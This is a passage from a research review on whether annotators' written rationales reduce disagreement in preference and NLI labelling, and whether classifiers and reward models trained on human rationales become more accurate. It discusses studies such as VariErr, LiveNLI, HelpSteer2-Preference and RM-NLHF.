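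Rationales may also omit some of what influenced a choice. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales, and 61.4% were classified as discussing correctness, 23.6% length, and only 5.9% stylistic traits such as friendliness or humour. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators who knew that these traits weren't among the criteria may have been influenced by them and written about something else.

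The results also depend heavily on how researchers count the reasons. The original paper's keyword search found words related to correctness in 12.9% of the rationales. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper lists the same words but reports 67.7% for the earlier dataset, and neither paper explains the difference.

### Which disagreements a rationale could reduce

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement in language annotation into the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes systematic from random variation. Requiring rationales seems most likely to reduce random variation, such as a misreading that the annotator wouldn't repeat. Systematic differences, such as one person's steady preference for short answers, should mostly remain even when annotators write rationales.

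Errors in the responses are the most promising of the ten causes because closer reading can catch them, but the possible gain is limited. In HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed on 24% of pairs, and errors contributed to 24% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified, so errors played a part in about 6% of all pairs. If rationales settled all of these cases, the share of pairs with a disagreement would fall from 24% to about 18% in HelpSteer2, and from 39% to about 34% in MultiPref.

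The real gain from catching these errors would probably be smaller than estimated, because many of the pairs also have another cause of disagreement, and two people can notice the same error but disagree about how much it matters. But the estimate doesn't include careless labels, which the classification can't detect. If those are common, requiring rationales could help more than estimated.

Unclear prompts need a different solution. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response describes itself as a server, while the other plays along and displays a command prompt. An annotator can write a good rationale for either without changing how they understood the request. The requester could see from the rationales that people had understood it differently, but any rise in agreement would come from the requester then clarifying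 the prompt or adding a rule for similar cases.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is also unlikely to eliminate disagreements about length and tone. In MultiPref, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could easily defend either one, depending on whether they want detailed advice or a quick answer. A rule that favours the shorter response would resolve this disagreement more directly than written rationales.

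Disagreements about refusals also often involve values. For example, one MultiPref prompt is about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline, and the other accepts some forms of it. People who disagree about this may have thought carefully and have good reasons. A developer that wants consistent labels on such questions has to decide on a policy and tell the annotators what it is.

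## Whether annotators who agree on a label give the same reasons

Requesters usually collect rationales to learn things such as which disagreements are mistakes or which qualities a reward model should score. This is harder if two people prefer the same response for different reasons, or if one person gives a different reason a month later. The best data on how much reasons vary come from natural language inference (NLI), an older labelling task that doesn't involve AI responses.

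In natural language inference (NLI), annotators read a short text, the premise, and a second sentence, the hypothesis. They choose "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle the matter. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, describe an item with a premise about a dog playing with a football and the hypothesis that the dog is happy. Two annotators chose entailment because a dog at play is most likely happy, and three chose neutral because it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy. Both groups understood the text but differed over how much everyday knowledge to bring to it.

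### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

Some crowd workers chose the same label for different reasons in LiveNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset by Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023). At least ten workers labelled each of its 122 items, highlighted the relevant words and explained their own labels in free text. Older NLI datasets often took labels from one group of people and explanations from another, so those explanations may not reflect why anyone chose the label.

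*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added a second round of annotation. In the first round, four annotators, three of them master's students and one an author of the paper, gave each of 500 items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In the second, at least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

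In one example, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted that reasoning. A third chose entailment and wrote only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four rejected, including its writer. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise gives a price in cents, then rejected this explanation in the second round, although two of the other three accepted it.

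Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it upholds their own explanation. Both entailment and contradiction are therefore errors on this item. If an item still has two or more labels after this check, the researchers treat the disagreement as label variation.

| Label | Explanations | Not upheld by their authors | Different labels on items | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
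| Entailment | 554 | 87 (16%) | 263 | 53 (20%) |
| Neutral | 977 | 61 (6%) | 403 | 23 (6%) |
| Contradiction | 402 | 73 (18%) | 212 | 53 (25%) |
| Total | 1,933 | 221 (11%) | 878 | 129 (15%) |

Annotators did not uphold 11% of their own explanations, including those they marked "I don't know". The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). That figure must count every item with at least one explanation its author didn't uphold, because the 129 erroneous labels could affect at most 129 items.

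Annotators judged whether an explanation made sense, not whether they would choose the label again, so the 11% doesn't measure self-consistency. Two of them accepted explanations for both neutral and contradiction on the newspaper item, and an annotator could also reject a clumsy explanation for a label they still believed in. The items came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary items.

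Annotators also saw their colleagues' explanations while judging their own, so some may have dropped a defensible label because nobody else had chosen it. The neutral labels show that an explanation isn't always bad when its writer rejects it. Annotators didn't uphold 61 of their own neutral explanations, but at least two of the other three annotators accepted 35 of these. Annotators can also uphold a bad explanation, since someone who misunderstands a text can misunderstand it again a month later. The other annotators rejected 92 neutral explanations that their writers upheld.

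Some explanations reveal accidental errors that the label alone would not show. One premise describes how little effort some people made to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. An annotator chose entailment and explained that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has such a speaker, so the explanation may belong to a different item. Without the explanation, a researcher might have taken the label for an unusual reading of the text.

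Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 for labels whose annotators upheld their own explanations, and 0.69 for labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Like the filters on preference labels, this check raises agreement by removing labels. When annotators judged only their own work, items still had an average of 1.5 labels, down from 1.76.

### Whether the explanations were needed to find errors

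Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well other people or software could predict which labels would turn out to be errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. Ranking labels by how often the other annotators accepted their explanations put 47 there, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, put 46 there.

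Counting how many of the four annotators chose each label found 42 errors without using the explanations. The best ranking over the whole list didn't use them either. It used the same count and broke ties by the probability a small language model gave each label while training on the data. Its average precision, which measures how consistently errors come first, was 50.4%, compared with 46.5% for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments of the explanations.

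A requester with several labels per item can therefore find many suspicious labels by counting, without paying anyone to read rationales. Conformity could explain part of this success, since annotators who saw that they were alone in their choice may have been more willing to disown it. Counting doesn't work for preference datasets with only one label per comparison.

### Standing by a minority label

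The second round also lets researchers compare two definitions of annotator error: departing from the group's consensus, and later rejecting one's own explanation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the VariErr data.

Their framework starts from the label that a particular annotator believes is right for a particular item:

annotator's own reading = shared reading of the item + annotator's personal difference

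The annotator's label can differ from this reading because the item is hard, because the annotator has a general habit such as being strict, or because they were tired or distracted at the time. These three causes are sources of error, while personal differences in reading are label variation.

Chew and colleagues found that the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items (an odds ratio of 9.05). They describe a departure as roughly nine times more likely, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller. In their model, a typical annotator's probability of departing from the consensus is about 35% for ambiguous items and about 6% for others, a ratio of about six.

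Annotators were slightly less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68, or a drop from about 8% to 6% for a typical annotator). Those who disagreed with the consensus on these items mostly seem to have believed their labels, which fits label variation better than carelessness. But Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations rather than from an independent reading of the texts, so their definition of ambiguity may have produced part of both results.

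A requester who defines an error as any departure from consensus would correct the annotator who thinks the dog's happiness is obvious, while a requester who counts only reasons the annotator later rejects would see nothing to correct.

### How often labels and reasons match

Free-text explanations rarely use the same words, so researchers need a way to group them to compare them. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts NLI explanations into eight types. "Absence of mention" covers explanations based on information missing from the premise, and "inferential knowledge" covers those based on how things usually happen. Other types concern word meanings, grammar or logical conflict. Two people who sorted the same explanations agreed with a kappa of 0.862.

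Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, used these types to sort all 1,933 explanations in VariErr and 1,404 in LiveNLI. They then compared pairs of annotators, using the four from VariErr and four LiveNLI workers who had 115 items in common. In both datasets, kappa for labels among pairs who gave the same type of reason was higher than kappa for types of reason among pairs who chose the same label. Hong and colleagues conclude that annotators with the same type of reason usually choose the same label, while those with the same label often reason differently.

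The paper's own figures for how often reasons match don't fit this conclusion well.

| How the four labels split | VariErr items | VariErr pairs with the same type of reason | LiveNLI items | LiveNLI pairs with the same type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 44% | 76% | 22% | 62% |
| Three and one | 29% | 60% | 35% | 56% |
| Two and two | 23% | 56% | 23% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 4% | 50% | 20% | 54% |

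Four annotators form six pairs. All six pairs match on the label if everyone agrees, three match if the annotators split three to one, two if they split two to two, and one if all three labels appear. Averaged over the items, pairs in VariErr therefore matched on the label 67% of the time and on the type of reason 66% of the time. In LiveNLI, the figures were 50% and 58%.

The number of pairs that match on both label and type of reason is the same whether one starts from matching labels or matching reasons. In VariErr, then, people who gave the same type of reason must have chosen the same label about as often as the reverse, and in LiveNLI less often. Correcting for chance should move the result further from the paper's conclusion, because two people are more likely to match by luck on three labels than on eight types of reason.

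Some annotators gave an item more than one label, and the kappas may have been calculated using a different treatment of these cases from the one in the table. Until someone resolves the mismatch, it is safer to conclude only that annotators often choose the same label for different reasons and often give the same reason for different labels.

When all four annotators chose the same label, 24% of annotator pairs in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI still gave different types of reason. Two people who sorted a sample of these explanations by type agreed only about five times in six, so inconsistent sorting could account for much of the VariErr figure, but it is less likely to explain all of the LiveNLI figure.

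Annotators who gave the same type of reason also chose different labels quite often. On LiveNLI items where four annotators split two and two, 60% of pairs gave the same type of reason, an average of 3.6 of the six pairs per item. Only two of the six pairs agreed on the label, so at least 1.6 of the four pairs that disagreed, or 40%, must have given the same type of reason.

One such pair judged a premise about an author who began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency. The hypothesis was that the hunches weren't realistic. Both annotators pointed out that the text doesn't settle this, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction, writing, "It wasn't stated that the hunches were not realistic." Under the usual definitions, missing information makes an item neutral, so the second annotator seems to have read the text correctly but misunderstood the labels.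 A requester could fix this by explaining the labels again, but the rationale is the only sign of the misunderstanding.

Another LiveNLI worker also chose contradiction, but argued that an author planning to write about a subject probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. Explaining the labels can't resolve that disagreement unless the requester also specifies how much background knowledge annotators may use.

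Annotators also seem to favour particular kinds of reason. One LiveNLI worker relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in only 16%, though both explained the same items. A rationale therefore reflects the annotator's habits as well as the item. A requester who collects one rationale per item and gives each annotator a different batch could mistake these habits for differences between the items.

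### When the evidence changes but the annotator doesn't

Riedler and colleagues chose 225 items whose premises were captions of photographs. For each item, the same five of the 21 annotators judged the hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photograph. They gave a label, a short explanation and a confidence score each time.

Annotators didn't agree more when they saw the photograph. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. For the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five annotators chose neutral on the hypothesis that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photograph, two stayed neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment because he was hunting. Annotators had more details to notice in the photograph, and they noticed different ones.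 Rationales could have the same effect on preference labels if they make annotators read long responses more closely.

The researchers then compared each annotator's two explanations on the 170 items where the amount or pattern of disagreement had changed, which gave 850 pairs. In 414 pairs, both the label and the reason changed. In 234, both stayed the same. In 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. The remaining 45 pairs were unclear or combined a new label with a similar reason.

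The reason changed in 40% of the pairs with the same label and a clear comparison (157 of 391). A photograph can give an annotator a better reason for the same answer, so people might not change their reasons this often if they saw the same item again. The 850 pairs also leave out 28 items whose label distribution didn't change, and reasons may have been steadier on those. Two researchers independently classified 101 of the pairs and agreed on 89%, so a few of the apparent changes may be misclassifications.

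The result shows that annotators can repeat a label but give a different reason for it. A requester who tests self-consistency by comparing only labels would count all 157 pairs as stable.

Annotators were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On the caption versions, their average confidence was 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous items and 4.7 on items that split three to two. Discarding low-confidence labels would therefore leave many of the disagreements in the data.

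### Comparing highlighted passages

Software can compare excerpt rationales by counting the words two people both highlighted, but the result depends on how much each person tends to highlight. Suppose two annotators prefer egg recipe B because it covers eggs from the fridge. One highlights "if it is large and straight from the fridge" and the other also includes "a little longer". They share nine of the twelve words, an overlap of 75%, although their reasons are identical. If a third annotator also values completeness but highlights only the sentence about cold water, the overlap with either of them is zero.

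Excerpts can also differ by social group. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard collected rationales for sentiment and common-sense reasoning tasks from six groups, balanced by age and ethnicity. They found systematic disagreement between the groups, and the rationales of the 16 language models they tested best matched those of older and white annotators.

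If most annotators come from one group, keeping only labels whose excerpts resemble other people's may also discard more labels from everyone else, because the majority's excerpts will have more matches. People can choose the same label but highlight different words, so the requester could miss this by checking only whether the groups chose similar labels before the filter.

### What carries over to comparing AI responses

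Natural language inference (NLI) labels have definitions, so a reason can fail to support the label an annotator chose. For example, "the text doesn't say" supports "neutral" but not "contradiction". Preference labels often have no such definition. "B is longer" can be a reason to prefer B or to reject it, and length is a common source of disagreement in preference data. Two annotators who tick "length" may therefore agree on which response is longer but prefer different ones. The link between reasons and labels is probably weaker for preferences than for NLI, unless the guidelines specify which qualities count in a response's favour.

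Annotators who give different reasons for the same preference may still have judged the responses in the same way. Two annotators comparing long responses may notice the same five advantages of B, but each write down a different one. The requester could check by showing each annotator the other's reason and asking whether it also influenced their choice, though some people will say yes to any reason that sounds good.

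To use the second round of VariErr for preferences, a requester would have to add a step in which annotators choose again before seeing any explanations. Asking only whether an explanation makes sense would catch an annotator who had overlooked the cooking time in recipe A. It wouldn't catch someone who picked B on a whim and praised its friendly tone, because a friendly tone is a sensible reason to prefer B.

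Comparing an annotator's two answers would then help separate mistakes from unsettled preferences. If the annotator switches to A and now rejects their old reason as a misreading, the first label was probably a mistake, and correcting it would make sense. If they switch but still count B's friendliness in its favour, they have probably changed how much weight they give it. The requester has then learned that the preference is weak, and changing the label from B to A would hide this.

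## Training text classifiers on human rationales

Rationales could be worth collecting even if they don't change any labels, because a model can learn from them directly. Someone who labels a film review "positive" doesn't show which words justify the label, so the model has to work that out from many examples. A rationale identifies some of those words. If this helps the model avoid accidental patterns, the model should need fewer examples and classify unfamiliar texts more accurately.

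Researchers have tested this idea since 2007, mostly on classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Most of the experiments below use the same labels with and without rationales, so any gain in these comes from what the rationales add to training, not from more careful labelling.

### Deleting the reasons from film reviews

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers highlighted phrases that supported the known label in 1,800 of the reviews, usually seven or eight per review.

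The classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A total above zero means "positive" and a total below zero means "negative". Ordinary training keeps the weights small while penalizing each positive review whose total is below 1 and each negative review whose total is above −1.

Zaidan and colleagues added the rationales in three steps:

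1. Make a copy of the review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and do the same for each of the other phrases. A review with eight phrases gives eight cut versions.
2. Require the classifier to be less sure of the label on each cut version than on the original, by a set margin.
3. Add a penalty wherever the difference is smaller than the margin, and choose the weights that keep all the penalties and the weights themselves small.

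In symbols, the requirement is:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ µ (1 − ξ)

Here x is the original review, v is the review with a phrase cut, w is the list of weights, and y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin is µ, and ξ is the share of the margin that the classifier misses. The left-hand side is the total weight of the words that disappear from the review when the phrase is cut, multiplied by y.

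Suppose a positive review contains the words "Spielberg", "superb" and "thin", and the annotator highlighted "superb". Label-only training has given these words weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, and every other word a weight of zero. (The real system also adjusts for the length of the review.) The review scores 1.1, which satisfies the label. Without "superb" it scores 0.8, a difference of 0.3. If the required margin is 0.5, this difference is 40% too small, and the classifier incurs a penalty. Raising the weight of "superb" to 0.5 removes the penalty, and the weight of "Spielberg" can then fall to 0.6 with the review still scoring 1. The classifier is now less likely to mistake a bad review of a Spielberg film for a good one.

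With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. When only half of the reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. Training on 800 reviews with rationales gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly higher than training on 1,600 reviews without them. Adding rationales therefore improved accuracy at least as much as doubling the number of reviews, although it roughly doubled the time most annotators spent on each review.

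A classifier trained on the full reviews did better than one trained on the reviews with the highlighted phrases removed, which in turn did better than one trained only on those phrases.

The gain was statistically significant, but the test set had only 200 reviews, so it amounts to about seven more correct answers. The test reviews came from the same website as the training reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether rationales would also improve accuracy on other kinds of text.

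All the rationales used in training came from one person, but the benefit doesn't seem to depend on that person's skill. In *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner used a different training method and reported significant gains with each annotator's rationales.

The benefit may not depend on human annotators. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that software-generated rationales helped as much as human ones. A requester who only wants to point a classifier to informative words may not need to pay people to mark them.

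### Other ways to train on rationales

Neural networks don't have a single weight for each word, so researchers developed other ways to use rationales. One is to train a network to predict both the label and the words the annotator highlighted. Both tasks use the same internal parts of the network, so learning to predict the highlighted words might also improve its label predictions.

Another method steers the network's attention, the weights that control how much it draws on each word. Training adds a penalty when these weights differ from the annotator's highlights. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) credits Zhang and colleagues (2016) with showing that this can improve text classification. In the paper's experiments, people also preferred the explanations from a classifier trained this way.

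A model can take free-text rationales as extra input, or learn to write one along with its label. Much of the research on this uses *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that adds explanations to about 570,000 natural language inference items. According to *NILE* (2020), crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label, then wrote an explanation using those words. The workers were explaining labels the dataset already had, so e-SNLI can't show whether giving reasons changes people's labels.

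Giving a model the explanation as input can make it look better than it is. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) warn that written explanations often give away the label. For example, "There is no indication that the dog is sitting down" makes it almost certain that the label is "neutral". A person would also have to explain every new item, so classification would no longer be automatic.

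Even highlights can give away the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that highlights in e-SNLI cover close to 40% of the words when the label is "entailment" but only 16% when it is "neutral". A model could often guess the label from the amount of highlighting.

Having the model write the explanation avoids this problem, but it had not improved accuracy when Hase and Bansal reviewed the research. None of the four papers they cite on this approach, including the original e-SNLI paper, found a gain on the task itself. A model can apparently learn to write a sensible explanation without getting better at choosing the label.

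### Why human rationales can mislead a model

A passage that justifies a label to a person may not be enough for a model. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with human rationales, popularised two measures of this, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains. Sufficiency is the change in a model's confidence when it receives only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness is the change when it receives only the rest of the text. Suppose a model is 90% confident with the full text, 88% with only the highlights and 30% without them. Sufficiency is then 2 points and comprehensiveness is 60, so the highlights contain most of what the model needs.

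Carton, Rathore and Tan applied these measures to six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and found that human rationales often scored poorly. In one item, the task was to judge whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotator left the album's title out of the rationale. A person who has read the whole text can tell which album the rationale is about, but a model given only the highlighted words has no way to identify it. In another case, an annotator highlighted one insult in an abusive comment but missed a second. Removing the highlighted insult barely changed the model's confidence, because the other one was enough to identify the comment as an attack.

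A low score can also result from a flaw in the model. For one pair of sentences, the annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which are enough to show a person that the sentences conflict, but the model hadn't learned that these words are incompatible.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) measured how often rationales help a classifier and how often they mislead it. It tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions. BERT answered 68% of the questions correctly when given the full text and 74% when given only the sentences people had highlighted. The paper's figures imply that the highlights corrected a wrong answer on about 13% of questions and turned a right answer wrong on about 7%.

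In everyday use, no annotator highlights each new text for a classifier, so the researchers trained models to find the relevant passages. They also tried dozens of variations on the basic method.

| Dataset | Task | Labels only | Basic rationale training | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Check answers to questions about a text | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | Check claims against Wikipedia | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
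| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The basic method reduced accuracy on two of the three datasets. The best variants did better partly because they allowed for incomplete rationales. Leaving out relevant words had harmed accuracy much more than including irrelevant ones, so these variants penalised omissions more heavily or let the model read the unhighlighted text too. Training the model to ignore misleading rationales made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

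The last column probably overstates the gains, because the researchers chose the best of 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER, and the best of 36 for e-SNLI. If 72 equally good variants differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would beat the average by about 1.2 points. Luck of this size could explain most of the gain on FEVER but not the 3-point gain on MultiRC.

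### When an explanation adds something new

Hase and Bansal suggest that people may be unable to tell a model anything useful about some tasks, because it already has the information or can infer it from the examples. They tested this with an artificial task whose explanations clearly contained new information. Each item was a list of numbers, and its label depended on whether one number appeared more often than another. One of 500 codes at the start of the list determined which two numbers to count, and the explanations gave the code's meaning.

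A model trained on 5,000 labelled lists was right about 62% of the time. When it could look up explanations from other lists, its accuracy rose above 98%. Training on ten times as many labelled lists without explanations gave 87% accuracy. Explanations can therefore help much more than extra labels if they state a rule that the model can't easily infer and that also applies to other items.

Real explanations written for one item often don't help with others. One e-SNLI item has a premise about a baby playing with a guitar and the hypothesis "A blonde baby." The explanation, "Not all babies are blonde", is true but not much help with an item about a hunter and his dog. Looking up explanations did not improve results on e-SNLI or on two datasets about how people and things in a sentence are related. Those two datasets were a weaker test because they had only about 200 explanations each.

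The artificial task also tested whether explanations can steer a model away from a misleading cue. Every list contained a second pair of numbers that had no effect on the label. During training, this pair always gave the same answer as the correct pair, but in the test it did so only half the time. Even when the explanation named only the correct pair, accuracy was about 75%. A model that relied on both pairs would get about this score, because it would be right whenever they agreed and about half the time when they didn't.

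A person would read an explanation that names two numbers as an instruction to count them, but Hase and Bansal point out that the model only received two more numbers at the end of a list, with nothing to indicate what they were for. The deletion method for film reviews avoids this problem because the researchers decided in advance how a highlight should affect the weights. In the earlier example, even if every film called "superb" in the training reviews were by Spielberg, the margin would still force some of the weight onto "superb".

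Results on real text are more mixed. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Ludan and colleagues in which training on explanations made models rely less on misleading cues. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) cites one study that found gains on unfamiliar natural language inference data and another in which rationales didn't reliably help with unfamiliar text.

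### Results with newer models

Kamp and colleagues tested attention steering on 14 tasks with four small language models. Steering improved average performance over three runs on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT (a 2024 successor to BERT) and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 model-task combinations, about what one would expect if steering had no effect. Only 10 of the 27 gains were consistent across runs. Eight of the tasks involved spotting names or types of phrase, so their results may have little bearing on judgments of quality.

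In one task, models had to decide whether a sentence contained an argument about a subject such as the minimum wage. Steering raised BERT's F1 score, which accounts for both missed arguments and false alarms, by 14% on topics it hadn't trained on but only 1% on familiar ones. None of the other three models improved on the unfamiliar topics, so the result may depend on something particular to BERT.

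Kamp and colleagues also used a hate-speech dataset to compare two ways of combining several annotators' highlights. Keeping every word that anyone had marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words that everyone had marked. Words that only some annotators highlight can evidently be useful, so disagreement about rationales isn't necessarily noise.

Adding labelled examples may improve a classifier more than adding rationales. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 87,252 pathology reports to train models to identify where a cancer began. They then added either 96,679 short passages that specialists had highlighted or the same number of labelled reports. Their simpler model's accuracy was 88.5% with the original reports, 88.8% with the added passages and 90.3% with the added reports. A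 more complex model gained 0.4 points from the passages and 0.8 from the reports.

This seems to contradict the film-review experiment, where adding rationales helped at least as much as doubling the data. One reason may be that Metzner and colleagues treated each passage as a separate training example, so the model never learned which part of a full report mattered. However, they say that steering attention or predicting the highlighted words worked even less well in preliminary tests. Their model had also been trained on large amounts of medical text, while the film classifier started with no knowledge of language and had more to gain from rationales. The comparison involves unequal amounts of text, though, since an average report has nearly 600 words and an average highlighted passage has about 14.

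Shah and colleagues at Amazon found clearer gains with Mistral-7B, a 2023 model about 50 times the size of those Kamp and colleagues used. They trained it to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, a task close to judging AI responses. One version trained on ratings alone, and the other on ratings with written explanations. For naturalness, they trained models on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. Explanations reduced the error in 27 of these 30 comparisons.

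Language models wrote these explanations, however, and also supplied the ratings for the six datasets, so a lower error on those datasets means closer agreement with those models, not with people. The researchers also had one set of 500 conversations rated by human experts, and explanations reduced the error on naturalness there too. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't show that explanations written by people would have the same effect.

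Part of the gain remained when Shah and colleagues replaced the explanations with random words, drawn according to how often they appeared in the real ones. Averaged over the six datasets, the squared error for naturalness was 0.0180 with ratings alone, 0.0163 with random words and 0.0125 with real explanations. Random words therefore produced about 30% of the improvement without any reasoning. The researchers suggest that the extra words keep the model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

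These 2025 experiments did not test the most relevant combination, human rationales with a current language model. Kamp and Metzner used human rationales with small models, while Shah used a larger model with machine-written explanations. A test of this combination should include one version trained on random words and another on machine-written explanations. Without these controls, a gain over label-only training could come from the extra text, or from information that another model could have supplied more cheaply.

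## Training reward models on human rationales

Reward models have a harder task than the classifiers trained on highlighted words, because they have to compare two responses. Some researchers have trained reward models to imitate annotators' rationales, but in the largest test this gave worse results than training on preference labels alone. In more recent methods, the model writes its own reasons, which are then graded against the annotators' rationales. These methods have outperformed training on labels alone, but the gain may come more from the training method than from what the annotators wrote.

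### Scores and written verdicts

The usual reward model, in which the gap between two responses' scores sets the chance that people prefer one to the other, is called a Bradley-Terry model. It reads one response at a time, and training adjusts the scores to make this loss small for each labelled pair:

loss = −ln(chance the model gives to the annotator's choice)

The loss is about 0.1 if the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the rejected one and 2.3 if it scores 2.2 lower, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. It outputs only a number, so it cannot produce a rationale.

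A generative reward model reads both responses together, writes a comparison and then gives its verdict. The simplest way to train one on human rationales is to have it predict an annotator's rationale and then the verdict, one word at a time. The loss for each word is −ln of the probability the model gave to the word the annotator wrote.

### Imitating what annotators wrote

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained both kinds of model on HelpSteer2-Preference, whose annotators explained every choice. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and were trained on the same 6,766 pairs. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (maths and code).

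| What the model learned to produce | Overall accuracy | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (the original Llama model) | 84.0% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| One rationale per pair, then the verdict | 86.1% | 71.7% | 87.2% |
| Up to three rationales per pair, each with the verdict | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
| A sentence stating which response is better | 88.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| The verdict alone | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |
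| A Bradley-Terry score | 91.5% | 80.3% | 97.9% |
| A Bradley-Terry score, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% | 83.5% | 96.0% |

Training on full rationales gave 88.1%, about 2 points less than training on the verdict alone. The best Bradley-Terry model in the table reached 92.7%, but it also used the strength of each preference. The ordinary version was trained only on which response won, so its 91.5% is a fairer comparison with the verdict-only model. The team's best model overall, a Bradley-Terry model first trained on the dataset's helpfulness ratings, reached 94.1% without rationales.

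Wang and colleagues think a model may work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by relying on people's explanations. The table suggests that the reasons made little difference to overall accuracy. Removing them but keeping a sentence that stated only the winner changed accuracy by 0.3 points. Replacing that sentence with a bare label added another 1.6 points.

Another possible explanation is that long rationales weaken the training signal from the verdict. The rationales average roughly 80 words, so the verdict accounts for only a percent or two of the words the model learns to predict. Most of the training goes into reproducing the annotators' phrasing. Giving the verdict more weight in the loss would test this.

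The model trained on rationales beat the verdict-only model by 2.2 points on hard chat, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance, but scored 6 points lower on reasoning. Wang and colleagues say their data most resemble the hard chat category, and that reasons written about general conversations may not carry over to maths or code.

Training on up to three rationales per pair instead of one raised overall accuracy from 86.1% to 88.1%, and almost all of the gain came from hard chat. With one rationale per pair, the model was barely better at hard chat than the original Llama model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of reasons, which fits the evidence that people often make the same choice for different reasons. But three rationales also give the model more text to train on. Training a version on one rationale repeated three times would separate the two effects.

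The researchers warn that their dataset is small and that the annotators wrote rationales without a set format, so a larger dataset or more structured rationales might change the conclusion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models to imitate 11,846 to 11,928 human critiques from the later HelpSteer3 dataset. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model but rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Google's Gemma3-12B. Reinforcement learning on labels alone reached 65.9% and 67.4%, respectively, but it used about five times as many pairs and a different training method.

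### Using rationales as an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several comparisons of the same pair, and training makes the better ones more likely. With label-only training, a comparison earns 1 point if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. A random guess would be right half the time, so this also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give extra credit for reasons that match an annotator's. Their method, RM-NLHF, has four steps:

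1. The model writes eight comparisons of a pair.
2. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main arguments from each comparison and from the annotator's rationale, and scores how well they match.
3. A comparison earns nothing for a wrong verdict and 1 point for a right one, plus a bonus if the verdict is right and the match score is above 0.5.
4. Training makes comparisons that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

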